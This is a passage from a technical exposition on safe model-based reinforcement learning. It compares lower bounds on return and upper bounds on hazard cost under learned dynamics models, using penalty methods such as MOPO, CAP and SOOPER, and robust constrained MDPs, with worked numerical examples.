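$$\log J_r-L_r=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_r),\qquad \log J_s-L_s=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_s),\qquad q_s(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau)S(\tau)}{J_s}.$$

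Here $J_s=C_{\max}-J_c$ is the real expected safety reward. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) states the first identity for language models, where a run is a chain of reasoning. Each bound is exact only at its own ideal model. The ideal model for return, $q_r$, gives more weight to runs with high return, while the one for safety, $q_s$, gives more weight to runs that avoid hazards.

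For the robot, the safety reward is 0 in the fast lane and 1 otherwise, so $q_s$ has probabilities 0, 0.714 and 0.286. The table lists what different models can guarantee when the real return is 5.5 and the real cost is 0.3:

| Model (fast, slow, stuck) | Return is at least | Cost is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal for return: 0.545, 0.455, 0 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Ideal for safety: 0, 0.714, 0.286 | 0 | 0.3 |
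| Real dynamics: 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Slow lane only: 0, 1, 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Separate models recover both figures exactly. A shared model must give zero probability to getting stuck, where the reward is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity, and to the fast lane, where the safety reward is 0. This leaves only the slow lane. Using the real dynamics as the model gives two bounds that hold for any policy. With a budget of 0.35, the policy would pass under the separate models but fail under the shared one.

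How small can the total loss of a shared model be? Adding the two gaps and minimizing over $q$ gives

$$\min_q\big\{\mathrm{KL}(q\|q_r)+\mathrm{KL}(q\|q_s)\big\}=-2\log\sum_\tau\sqrt{q_r(\tau)\,q_s(\tau)},$$

and the minimum is at $q\propto\sqrt{q_r q_s}$. The sum is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, a measure of how far two distributions overlap, and minus its logarithm is the Bhattacharyya distance. The smallest total gap is therefore twice the Bhattacharyya distance between the two ideal models. *On the Renyi Divergence, Joint Range of Relative Entropies* (2015) identifies the same expression as the Rényi divergence of order ½. In the example, the coefficient is 0.570 and the total gap is 1.12, of which 0.79 falls on return and 0.34 on safety.

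Another way to write the result shows what the shared model can use:

$$e^{L_r}\,e^{L_s}\;\le\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_p\big[\sqrt{R(\tau)\,S(\tau)}\big]\Big)^2 .$$

A run contributes to the right-hand side only if it earns reward and avoids some hazard. If every rewarding run has the maximum cost, no shared model can give an informative bound on both reward and cost. If hazardous runs also earn little, as when a crash ends the task, the two ideal models are close and sharing loses little. It loses nothing when $R$ and $S$ are proportional across all runs. A designer who cares more about one bound can weight the gaps unequally, with $\alpha$ on return and $1-\alpha$ on safety. The best model is then proportional to $q_r^{\alpha}q_s^{1-\alpha}$, and the loss is $1-\alpha$ times the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$. *A Variational Characterization of Rényi Divergences* (2017) proves that such a minimum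 exists whenever the two distributions overlap.

The zeros in the table are partly an artefact of the reward's zero point. We can add a constant to the reward, bound the shifted reward, and subtract the constant from the bound. If we add 10 to every run's reward and 1 to its safety reward, using the real dynamics as the model guarantees a return of at least 5.08 and a cost of at most 0.38, far better than with the slow-lane model. With larger constants, both bounds approach the exact values.

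But the constant also magnifies any error in the correction. If we add 1,000 to the reward, the guaranteed return rises to 5.49, but an error of 0.01 in the average correction changes that guarantee by about 10, nearly twice the real return. Large constants make sense only for a model that is almost perfect, in which case the correction is hardly needed.

### Longer runs

The step-by-step objective uses Jensen's inequality twice. Eysenbach and colleagues write the discounted return as the expected reward at a random stopping time $H$, which has probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^H$, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. They first move the logarithm inside the average over stopping times, and then inside the average over runs of each length. Let $\rho_H$ be the expected reward at step $H$ under the real dynamics. The total gap is

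$$\Big(\log\mathbb{E}_H[\rho_H]-\mathbb{E}_H[\log\rho_H]\Big)+\mathbb{E}_H\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_H\,\|\,q_H^{\ast})\big],\qquad q_H^\ast\propto p\cdot r(s_H,a_H),$$

where $q_H$ is the model's distribution over runs up to that point.

The term in brackets does not depend on the model, so better training cannot reduce it. It is zero only if the expected reward is the same at every step. If the robot delivers one parcel every ten steps and earns 0.001 at the others, the guaranteed return is at most about a fiftieth of the real one, however good the model is. The gap is much smaller for safety reward, because that reward is close to its maximum at most steps. The other term has a different ideal model for each stopping time, so a single model cannot be ideal for all of them, even before cost is added.

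The paper also gives a more complex bound, with a learned discount, that can become exact. But the best model for this bound reweights whole runs by their total reward, so the next state depends on how much reward the agent has already received. This makes the model non-Markovian, and Eysenbach and colleagues had not found an algorithm for training it.

The cost bound has a further difficulty. When cost is at its maximum for a step, the safety reward for that step is 0, so a single hazardous step anywhere in the imagined runs makes the bound uninformative. A designer can avoid this by subtracting cost from a ceiling above the true maximum. The choice of ceiling matters a great deal. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 on 2 per cent of steps, at random, with $\gamma=0.99$, so that its real cost is 2. The last column assumes that the model has the right hazard frequency but differs from reality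 in other respects, by a KL divergence of 0.0001 at every step:

| Ceiling per step | Upper bound on cost, perfect model | Upper bound on cost, slightly wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 12.0 |

Each hazardous step counts too heavily if the ceiling is low, but a high ceiling makes the cost a small difference between two large numbers, so a slight model error outweighs it. The KL divergence in the aisle was 0.0073. If the error were that large at every step and the ceiling were 2, the bound would be about 105, which is above the highest cost any policy could incur.

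Comparing how often the model and reality produce each transition, rather than comparing whole runs, avoids some of this loss. Wei and colleagues describe such a lower bound from Transition Occupancy Matching, a method by Ma and colleagues (2023). It uses the discounted frequency of each transition under the policy, and it applies to safety reward in the same way. For a given model it is never looser than the step-by-step bound, because two processes can differ at every step and still visit the same places equally often. However, it is harder to estimate, because the classifier has to compare long-run frequencies under the current policy, and the logged data usually come from an older one.

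### Without the correction

If we run the policy in an optimistic model trained for return and add up the hazard costs, the total can be too high or too low. The direction of the error depends on how much reward lies near the hazard, as it does with a pessimistic model. When the fast lane's reward is 10, the ideal model for return gives the fast lane a probability of 0.545, so the predicted cost is 0.545, above the real cost of 0.3. When the reward is 2, the probability falls to 0.194, and the predicted cost of 0.194 is about a third too low.

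Dropping the correction is common in practice. Eysenbach and colleagues found that the correction hurt performance on continuous control tasks because it penalizes the agent for exploring where the model is wrong. The variant they scaled up, MnM-approx, keeps the optimistic model but trains the policy on the plain reward. It matched or beat an established model-based method on robotic benchmarks, but no longer maximizes a lower bound. In one of their grid worlds, where a coarse model blurred the obstacles, the agent trained without the correction tried to walk through a wall and never reached the goal.

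*Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss that pushes a model's transitions toward higher reward. The loss raised DreamerV3's mean score on a benchmark of Atari games from 97 to 153 per cent of human level. The method is designed for exploration and has neither a log-ratio correction nor a cost term, so the imagined return and cost are not bounds. A designer could still use such a model to find a policy and obtain the guarantees elsewhere.

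Evidence from a related method is more favourable to the correction. Wei and colleagues report that Aligned Latent Models, which extends the joint objective to compressed representations of the state, performed well only with its ratio term. Its value estimates were consistently too low, as we would expect of a lower bound.

The ratio can also give estimates instead of bounds. Multiplying each imagined run's reward or cost by $p(\tau)/q(\tau)$ gives the right average for both quantities, provided the model allows every run that matters. Wei and colleagues describe a method by Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) that does this for reward. In the ideal model for return, the fast lane's cost becomes $0.545\times0.55=0.3$, which is exact. Over long runs, however, the weights multiply. After 100 passes through the aisle, runs one standard deviation above and below the average log-weight differ in weight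 by a factor of about ten, so a few runs dominate the average. Weighting also can't account for runs that the model rules out. In the ideal model for safety, no run enters the fast lane, so the weighted cost there is 0, however many runs we simulate.

### When the classifier is wrong

All the bounds above use the true ratio, and Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their objective can stop being a lower bound if the classifier is not optimal. In the example, suppose the classifier cannot distinguish real transitions from imagined ones and always outputs 0.5, which makes every correction zero. With the ideal model for return, the supposed guarantee is then a return of 7.3, but the real return is 5.5. With the ideal model for safety, the supposed guarantee is a cost of 0, but the real cost is 0.3.

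Small errors matter too, because they accumulate over the run. If the estimated correction is too high by $\delta$ per step on average, the exponentiated bound grows by a factor of $e^{\delta/(1-\gamma)}$. For the robot with a real cost of 2, a ceiling of 2 and a perfect model, the correct bound is 2.8, but with $\delta=0.0001$ the reported bound is 0.8, which is below the real cost. The classifier makes this error if it outputs 0.500025 instead of 0.5, the correct output for a perfect model. A classifier trained on a realistic amount of data can't be expected to be accurate enough to avoid this, so over a horizon of 100 steps the step-by-step cost bound is more useful as a training signal than as a certificate.

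The classifier's errors are also unlikely to cancel out, because the model is trained to raise the classifier's estimate that its transitions are real. This favours transitions that the classifier wrongly accepts, so the optimizer's curse affects the correction too.

Some standard tricks for stabilizing classifiers bias the ratio directly. For their continuous control tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues used one-sided label smoothing, which trains the classifier to output 0.1 instead of 0 on imagined transitions. A perfectly trained classifier then has odds of

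$$\frac{C}{1-C}=\frac{P^\ast/q+0.1}{0.9}.$$

The correction should be 0 for a perfect model, but this formula gives 0.20 per step, which inflates the exponentiated bound by a factor of about 500 million at $\gamma=0.99$. For a transition that is impossible in reality, the correction should be minus infinity, but the formula gives −2.2. The smoothing did little harm in those experiments because the policy did not use the correction, but a designer who wants a guarantee has to undo the smoothing by computing $P^\ast/q=0.9\,C/(1-C)-0.1$.

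### An exponential objective that suits cost better

Joint training of model and policy did not begin with this bound. Chow, Ryu and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Model-based Policy Optimization*, had earlier derived a single objective for both, also with a log-ratio correction, but without taking the logarithm of the reward. For a fixed policy, its maximum over distributions of runs is

$$\frac1\eta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\eta R(\tau)}\big]=\max_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[R(\tau)]-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\},$$

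where $\eta>0$ sets how strongly large values count. By Jensen's inequality, the left-hand side is never below the real return. Eysenbach and colleagues criticize the objective for this reason. For small $\eta$ it is roughly the return plus $\eta/2$ times its variance, so it favours gambles. In their three-state test, the exponential method chose a state with slightly higher reward even though wind blew the agent out of it half the time, and it earned less overall. For the robot with $\eta=1$, the objective is 8.8, against a real return of 5.5.

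For cost, an upper bound is what we want. Replacing $R$ with $C$ gives

$$J_c(\pi,P^\ast)\;\le\;\frac1\eta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\eta C(\tau)}\big],$$

with no need for a safety reward, a ceiling or positive values. In the example the bound is 0.42 for $\eta=1$ and 0.31 for $\eta=0.1$, when the real cost is 0.3. The extra weight on variance is now an advantage, because it penalizes policies whose cost is concentrated in a few runs. Recall the policy that met a budget of 25 on average although one run in ten cost 100. With $\eta=0.05$ its bound is 55, so the same budget would rule it out.

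The weakness is in computing the bound. An algorithm cannot evaluate the left-hand side of the identity directly, so it searches for the model that maximizes the right-hand side. If the search stops early, the result is too low. Suppose it stops at a model with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which underestimates the hazard. With $\eta=1$ the result is 0.16, about half the real cost. The real dynamics would score exactly 0.3, so the result is a valid bound once the search has found a model that scores at least that high. But the algorithm cannot check this directly, because the real dynamics are unknown.

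The best model for this objective multiplies each run's probability by $e^{\eta C(\tau)}$, so it exaggerates hazards much as a cost-worst model does. Chow and colleagues derive the step-by-step form, in which each next state's probability grows exponentially with its value. Their algorithm fits the model to real transitions using those weights and trains a separate network to estimate the log-ratio, so an exponential bound on cost would also depend on a learned correction. Unlike the safety-reward bound, it would depend on a well-solved search too.

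## Keeping one neutral model and giving cost its own penalty

The bounds in the previous section require a classifier accurate to several decimal places. A simpler method keeps the nominal model, subtracts a penalty for the model's possible error from the reward, and adds a separate penalty to the cost. One short proof covers both penalties, but most published methods include only one. The versions that run on complex tasks replace the proven error bound with a tuned estimate.

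### One identity for both bounds

Let $f$ stand for either reward or cost, and let $V_f^\ast(s)$ be the real expected discounted sum of $f$ from state $s$ onward under the policy. Imagine a run whose first $k$ transitions come from the nominal model and whose later ones come from the real world. With $k=0$ the run is real, and as $k$ grows it becomes an imagined one. Raising $k$ by one replaces a single transition, so it changes the expected total only through that transition's effect on $V_f^\ast$. Adding up all these changes gives

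$$J_f(\pi,P^\ast)-J_f(\pi,\hat P)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t g_f(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad g_f(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P^\ast}[V_f^\ast(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}[V_f^\ast(s')].$$

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call this the telescoping lemma in *MOPO*. It is an exact equality, and its average is taken over the situations the policy meets inside the model, which the designer can simulate.

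The unknown part is $g_f$. Let $D_f$ be the difference between the highest and lowest values that $V_f^\ast$ can take, and let $u(s,a)$ be at least the total variation distance between $\hat P$ and $P^\ast$ at that state and action. Moving $u$ of probability from one next state to another changes the expected value by at most $D_f u$, in either direction. So

$$J_r(\pi,P^\ast)\ge\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r-\gamma D_r u\big)\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi,P^\ast)\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(c+\gamma D_c u\big)\Big].$$

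These inequalities apply the simulation lemma in both directions. They hold for every policy simultaneously, so they remain valid when the policy is chosen by optimization, unlike the nominal estimates. Both require $u$ to cover the model's error everywhere, so they share one failure probability, as do the bounds from an uncertainty set.

The derivation assumes that the reward and cost functions are known. If the agent also learns the cost function, with an error of at most $\epsilon$ per step, the cost bound needs an additional $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ term. The simulation lemma in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) includes such a term for reward.

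### Two signals, two scales

In the three-outcome example, up to 0.1 of the probability could move between outcomes. Reward ranges from 0 to 10, so its penalty is $10\times0.1=1.0$. Cost ranges from 0 to 1, so its penalty is $1\times0.1=0.1$. Discounting doesn't apply because there is only one step. The nominal return of 5.5 becomes a lower bound of 4.5, and the nominal cost of 0.3 becomes an upper bound of 0.4. The reward-worst and cost-worst models gave the same two bounds.

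A single penalty would not work for both reward and cost. A penalty of 0.1 is too small for reward, since it would give a lower bound of 5.4 on a return that might really be 4.5. Raising the penalty to 1.0 would make the upper bound on cost 1.3, which is useless because a run's cost can't exceed 1.

The scale must come from the signal's range, not its largest absolute value. When the hazard lane's reward is −1, rewards run from −1 to 5, so the penalty is 0.6 and the bound is 1.6, which is the true worst case. Yu and colleagues multiply the total variation distance by $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, but they define the distance as twice the half-sum defined earlier. Using the half-sum in their formula gives a penalty of 0.5 and a bound of 1.7, and the real robot's return could fall below that. A cost that is never negative avoids this error because its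 range is no larger than its maximum.

The penalty can give a looser bound than a worst-case model because it treats all the moved probability as if it went from the best next state to the worst. Suppose there is so little data that 0.6 of the probability may move. With a hazard-lane reward of 10, the penalty is then 6.0 and the lower bound on return is −0.5, though no outcome has a return below 0. The reward-worst model gives 1.0, because only 0.3 of the probability started in the fast lane. The penalized bounds can never be tighter than the worst-case ones, since they hold for every model within distance $u$.

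Over long runs the scales become large. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards between 0 and 10 per step and costs between 0 and 1, the penalty weights are 990 and 99. Suppose $u$ is 0.04 in the aisle and zero elsewhere, and the robot spends one step in fifty there. The discounted sum of $u$ is then 0.08, so the bound on return falls by 79 and the bound on cost rises by 7.9. Knowing more about the task can make these penalties much smaller. If the only hazard is a collision that costs 1 and ends the run, $D_c$ is 1 and the cost penalty drops to 0.08.

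### Penalizing cost alone

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on the cost half of the lemma. The method, known as CAP, maximizes the model's plain reward subject to an inflated constraint:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\beta\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]\le b,$$

where $\beta$ plays the part of $D_c$. If $u$ covers the model's error, any policy that satisfies this constraint in the model also satisfies the real budget. The agent then runs the policy, adds the new data to its log, refits the model and solves again.

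For a world with finitely many states $S$ and actions $A$, Ma and colleagues derive $u$ from visit counts:

$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\ln\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}},$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of logged visits and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. Replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/K$ extends the guarantee to all $K$ policies that the agent tries during training, so in principle it never has to deploy an unsafe one.

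The formula needs far more data than Ma and colleagues collect in their own test world, a grid of 64 cells with four actions. The agent there collects 15,000 transitions, or about 59 for each pair of state and action. At 95 per cent confidence and 59 visits, $u$ is 1.16, although a total variation distance cannot exceed 1. Their budget is 0.1, apparently as an average per step. With $\gamma=0.99$ and costs of up to 1, even a policy with no predicted cost would meet that budget only if $u$ averaged 0.001, which takes about 78 million visits per pair. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that with the theoretical penalty the problem "might admit no solutions".

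In practice CAP therefore uses $\kappa/\sqrt{n}$ for small worlds and $\kappa$ times a heuristic uncertainty for large ones. After each episode it updates the scale from the real cost:

$$\kappa\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\kappa+\alpha\,(J_c-b)\big),$$

with a step size $\alpha$. On large tasks, the cost of a single episode stands in for $J_c$. The Lagrange multiplier follows a similar rule, but it sets the price of the predicted cost, whereas $\kappa$ changes the prediction itself. In the grid world the initial $\kappa$ comes from a search, which starts at a high value such as 10 and halves it until the problem has a solution.

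Across 100 random grids, the tuned version had no violations in 30 rounds of training, and its average cost was 0.098 against the limit of 0.1. Without a penalty, about ten of the 30 policies violated the limit. The best fixed scale, 0.1, averaged 0.7 violations and a lower return (0.454 against 0.494). Ma and colleagues take these results as support for their theorem, but the theorem does not cover a tuned $\kappa$. They also write in their appendix that the first policy may break the constraint, which is hard to reconcile with zero violations.

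They then tested two larger tasks. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner has to keep its speed below a limit, so reward and cost conflict directly. In Car-Racing, a car steered from images must never skid. The table compares fixed scales with the tuned one after 100 episodes of the first task and about 200 of the second:

| $\kappa$ | HalfCheetah return | Cost (limit 152) | Episodes over limit | Car-Racing return | Cost (limit 0) | Episodes over limit |
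|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| Tuned | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |

Tuning finds a better balance than any of the fixed scales, and it needs little data. On HalfCheetah it used 100,000 steps, while FOCOPS, a competing method that learns without a model, used a million. FOCOPS ended slightly over the limit, after about 200 episodes of violation. But a fixed scale of 1 produced fewer violations than tuning on both tasks. The tuning rule raises $\kappa$ only after a real episode has gone over budget, so it relies on the violations that a guarantee is supposed to prevent. It also requires running policies in the real world, so a designer who has only a log can't use it.

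For skidding, where the cost is either 0 or 1, the implementation departs further from the lemma. A network outputs a score for the hazard, the program adds the uncertainty to that score, and the step's cost is 1 if the sum is positive. The inflated cost therefore cannot exceed 1 per step, while the lemma may require a penalty of up to 99 at $\gamma=0.99$.

CAP leaves reward unpenalized, so it gives no lower bound on return. The designer can get one without retraining by running the final policy in the same model once more with $\gamma D_r u$ subtracted from the reward, although this bound is only as reliable as $u$.

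### Penalizing reward alone

Most work on learning from a fixed log has the opposite gap, bounding reward but not cost. MOPO, the algorithm of Yu and colleagues, has no cost term. It plans with $r-\gamma D_r u$ as its reward, and they show that this maximizes a lower bound on the real return. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the same penalty for real robots and also changes only the reward.

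The reward penalty discourages the agent from entering unfamiliar places, but it does not reliably protect against hazards because a large enough reward outweighs it. Suppose a well-known route has a return of 5 and a cost of 0.3. A less familiar one has a predicted return of 7 and the same predicted cost, with $u=0.1$ and the ranges of the earlier example. After a penalty of 1.0, the unfamiliar route still scores 6, so the agent takes it. Its real cost may be 0.4, but a budget of 0.35 would not stop the agent because the model still predicts 0.3. Yu and colleagues say a potential benefit of their soft penalty is that the agent can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar ground. That is reasonable for return, but each of those actions may incur a hazard cost that the model does not predict.

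MOReL replaces the soft penalty with a threshold. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a practical version in which a state-action pair counts as unknown if any two of several networks disagree too much about the next state. The run then halts in the artificial absorbing state. This hides the hazards beyond the threshold unless the designer assigns the maximum cost $c_{\max}$ to every step after the halt.

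Even that charge does not cover errors below the threshold. The theorem in *MOReL* (2020) bounds the gap in return using the largest error among the known pairs, a total variation distance $\alpha$, as well as the time until the agent reaches an unknown pair. For cost, the same reasoning gives

$$J_c(\pi,P^\ast)\le J_c(\pi,\hat P_{\text{halt}})+\frac{\gamma\,\alpha\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\hat P_{\text{halt}}$ is the model with the costly absorbing state, and both runs start from the same distribution of states. Even with $\alpha=0.001$, the last term is 9.9 at $\gamma=0.99$ and $c_{\max}=1$.

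### Keeping a safe policy in reserve

SOOPER, a more recent algorithm, makes the cost penalty easier to satisfy by applying it to a policy that is already cautious. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) introduces SOOPER as a way for a robot to learn in the real world while staying within its budget. The algorithm starts from a fallback policy, which might come from a simulator or a log, and which Wendl, As and colleagues assume is safe but mediocre. The penalized cost $c+\lambda_p\lVert\sigma_n\rVert$ applies to this fallback policy, where $\sigma_n$ is the model's uncertainty about the next state after $n$ episodes and $\lambda_p$ is the penalty weight, not a Lagrange multiplier.

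Before each action, the robot adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the fallback policy forever. If the total is below the budget, it takes the action. Otherwise it switches to the fallback policy for the rest of the run. Suppose the budget is 15 and the robot has accumulated a discounted cost of 8 after 50 steps. The pessimistic estimate for the next action is 12, which discounting at $\gamma=0.99$ reduces to 7.3. The total is 15.3, so the robot switches. Switching now keeps the expected cost within budget because the previous action passed the same check.

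SOOPER is optimistic about reward. It adds a multiple of the same $\sigma_n$ to the reward, so the robot seeks out situations where it has something to learn. Whenever an imagined run would trigger the switch, the run ends there, with a pessimistic estimate of the fallback policy's remaining return as its final reward. The robot therefore learns to avoid the switch if it can get more reward without it. Since this leaves no constraint to handle, any standard algorithm can do the planning.

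Wendl and colleagues prove that the real cost stays within budget in every episode with high probability. Their assumptions include smooth dynamics, Gaussian noise and an uncertainty estimate that covers the truth. They also prove that the total shortfall in return, compared with the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes. This long-run result gives no lower bound on the current policy's return. To get one, the designer would again have to subtract the uncertainty from the reward instead of adding it.

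The theoretical penalty weight is as impractical as CAP's. It is proportional to

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d})\,\beta_N}{\sigma},$$

where $d$ is the number of state variables, $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\beta_N$ sets the width of the confidence set. With $\gamma=0.99$, $d=4$, $\sigma=0.1$, $\beta_N=2$ and a constant of 1 in front, the weight is 5,940. An uncertainty of just 0.001 at every step would then add 594 to a cost that cannot exceed 100. In an experiment on balancing a pole, Wendl and colleagues varied the weight directly. Larger weights kept the cost within budget more consistently, and smaller ones gave higher returns.

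On five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the fallback policy, SOOPER stayed within budget throughout learning. Its return matched or beat that of every competing method that also stayed within budget. On a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, it roughly doubled the fallback policy's reward without exceeding the budget in any of five repetitions. These results show that the method works, but they don't test the bound itself, because the experiments measured undiscounted averages and the theorem concerns discounted cost.

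In one of the car experiments, Wendl and colleagues used MOPO to train the fallback policy on about ten minutes of driving data, subtracting uncertainty from the reward and adding it to the cost. SOOPER then improved on this policy while staying within the budget.

Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, apply the same idea without a dynamics model. They train separate networks to estimate future reward and future cost. For actions that look unsafe or lie outside the data, one multiplier pushes the cost estimates above a chosen threshold, and another pushes the reward estimates below a separate threshold. Crossing a threshold does not guarantee that an estimate bounds the real value. The printed objective for reward would push those estimates up instead of down, so its sign should be checked before implementing the method.

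### When no policy fits the budget

The most serious practical objection to penalties is that they can rule out every policy, as CAP's theoretical version does. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace part of the problem to the proof. The usual argument lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They track instead how much the real and modelled distributions still overlap. If the total variation distance is at most $u$ everywhere, at least a fraction $1-u$ of the overlap survives each step, which gives

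$$\big|J_c(\pi,P^\ast)-J_c(\pi,\hat P)\big|\le c_{\max}\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-u)}\Big)$$

and the same for reward. No bound that uses only $u$ can be tighter.

With $\gamma=0.99$, $c_{\max}=1$ and $u=0.04$ everywhere, the old penalty is 396 and the new bound is 80, out of a maximum cost of 100. At $u=0.001$ the figures are 9.9 and 9.0. The new bound is much tighter only where the old guarantee was already useless. When the error varies from state to state, a designer can get much of the same benefit by summing the expected error along the imagined run and capping the total at 1. For a constant error of 0.04, this method gives 88.

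A penalty can also be too large because it ignores where the uncertain transitions lead. Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, point out that several candidate next states may have similar futures. If the model is uncertain whether the robot will pass a pillar on the left or the right, $u$ is large. But if both sides are equally safe, $g_c$ is zero and no penalty is needed. Their method samples candidate models instead of penalizing uncertainty. Yu and colleagues offer another remedy, which measures how far the probability has to move and assumes that nearby states have similar values. They prefer not to rely on this assumption because it is generally impossible to verify.

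Excessive caution also affects results. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the log contains expert behaviour.

SOOPER has the most convincing reply to this objection. Its penalty has to be small only along the path of one cautious policy, where a designer is most likely to have data, and the fallback policy is always available if nothing better passes the check. This reply depends on the assumption that a safe policy exists and that somebody has found it. Without one, the problem may be infeasible simply because the log is too small to support any guarantee at that budget, and lowering $\kappa$ until a solution appears adds no evidence.

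### When the models agree and are wrong

Both inequalities require $u$ to be at least as large as the real error, but nobody computes such a $u$ outside small tabular environments. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) explains that MOPO replaces this upper bound with a heuristic from an ensemble, a handful of networks fitted to the same data.

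The choice of heuristic affects what the penalty measures. MOPO, and CAP on HalfCheetah, use the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state. This mostly measures how random the world is, not how wrong the model is. If a person steps into the aisle with probability 0.14, and the log is large enough for the model to learn this probability exactly, the standard deviation of that event is still 0.35, so the penalty stays high even though the error is zero. A network that is wrong but predicts a small standard deviation receives almost no penalty. SOOPER uses the spread between the networks' predictions, which shrinks as those predictions converge.

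Networks can still agree and be wrong, because those with similar designs and the same data tend to make the same mistakes. The usual defence is that the spread of their predictions works in practice. Wendl and colleagues report that it was reliable in their experiments, and they note that a designer can recalibrate it afterwards. Recalibration and a tuned $\kappa$ can both correct an estimate that is too small by roughly the same factor everywhere, but neither can help where the estimate is zero. If five networks agree that an unvisited aisle is empty, their spread is zero, and so is any multiple of it. Justifying a larger $u$ there requires either data from the aisle or an assumption about the dynamics in unvisited places.

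## Using a separate worst-case model for return and for cost

Because a penalty can exaggerate the possible harm, a designer may prefer to search the uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ for the models that really do the most harm, one for return and one for cost. The robust constrained MDP builds both searches into the planning problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}J_r(\pi,P)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\max_{P'\in\mathcal P}J_c(\pi,P')\le b.$$

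The constraint can use a different model from the objective, so its model is written $P'$. Finding the policy that solves this problem is hard, and *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* is one of several papers that propose algorithms for it. With a rectangular set, checking an existing policy is much easier.

### Two models stand in for all of them

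The designer wants a policy to keep both promises in every model the data allow. There may be infinitely many such models, but testing two of them is enough. For a fixed policy $\pi$ and a promised return $L$,

$$J_r(\pi,P)\ge L\ \text{ and }\ J_c(\pi,P)\le b\ \text{ for every }P\in\mathcal P\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\min_{P\in\mathcal P}J_r(\pi,P)\ge L\ \text{ and }\ \max_{P\in\mathcal P}J_c(\pi,P)\le b.$$

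The left side implies the right because it applies to every model in $\mathcal P$, including the reward-worst and cost-worst models. The right side implies the left because any model $P$ in the set has a return at least as high as the reward-worst model's, and so at least $L$, and a cost no higher than the cost-worst model's, and so at most $b$. If no model reaches an extreme, the same argument works with the limiting value.

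Wang and colleagues point out that a policy satisfying the robust constraint satisfies the constraint in every model in the set. They also note that with a rectangular set, the worst model is the same at every time step. This guarantee therefore still holds if the real dynamics change over time, provided they stay inside the set.

For the robot with one action, the guarantees are a return of at least 4.5 and a cost of at most 0.4. Neither guarantee is too cautious on its own, because one model in the set has a return of 4.5 and another has a cost of 0.4. No model has both, so the two figures are not a joint forecast of return and cost.

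### When the search or the set falls short

If the search for a worst case stops too early, its bounds are too optimistic. Any model it finds belongs to the set, so that model's cost can't exceed the true maximum and may be below it. Suppose the search moves only 0.06 of the permitted 0.1 into the robot's fast lane. It reports a cost of 0.36, so the policy passes a budget of 0.38 although its real cost may be 0.4. For return, the search overestimates the minimum, so the guaranteed return is too high.

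*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* includes this error in its theorem. At every policy update, its algorithm runs one gradient search for the model with the lowest reward and another for the model with the highest cost. If each search comes within $\epsilon$ of the true worst case, the guarantee on the constraint loosens by $\epsilon$. In a small tabular problem, $\epsilon$ can be made arbitrarily close to zero. With continuous states, the paper relies on a large enough neural network to keep $\epsilon$ small.

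A rectangular set also allows a check that does not depend on the search. Let $W(s)$ be any guess at the worst-case cost from state $s$ onward. If every state satisfies

$$W(s)\;\ge\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')W(s')\Big],$$

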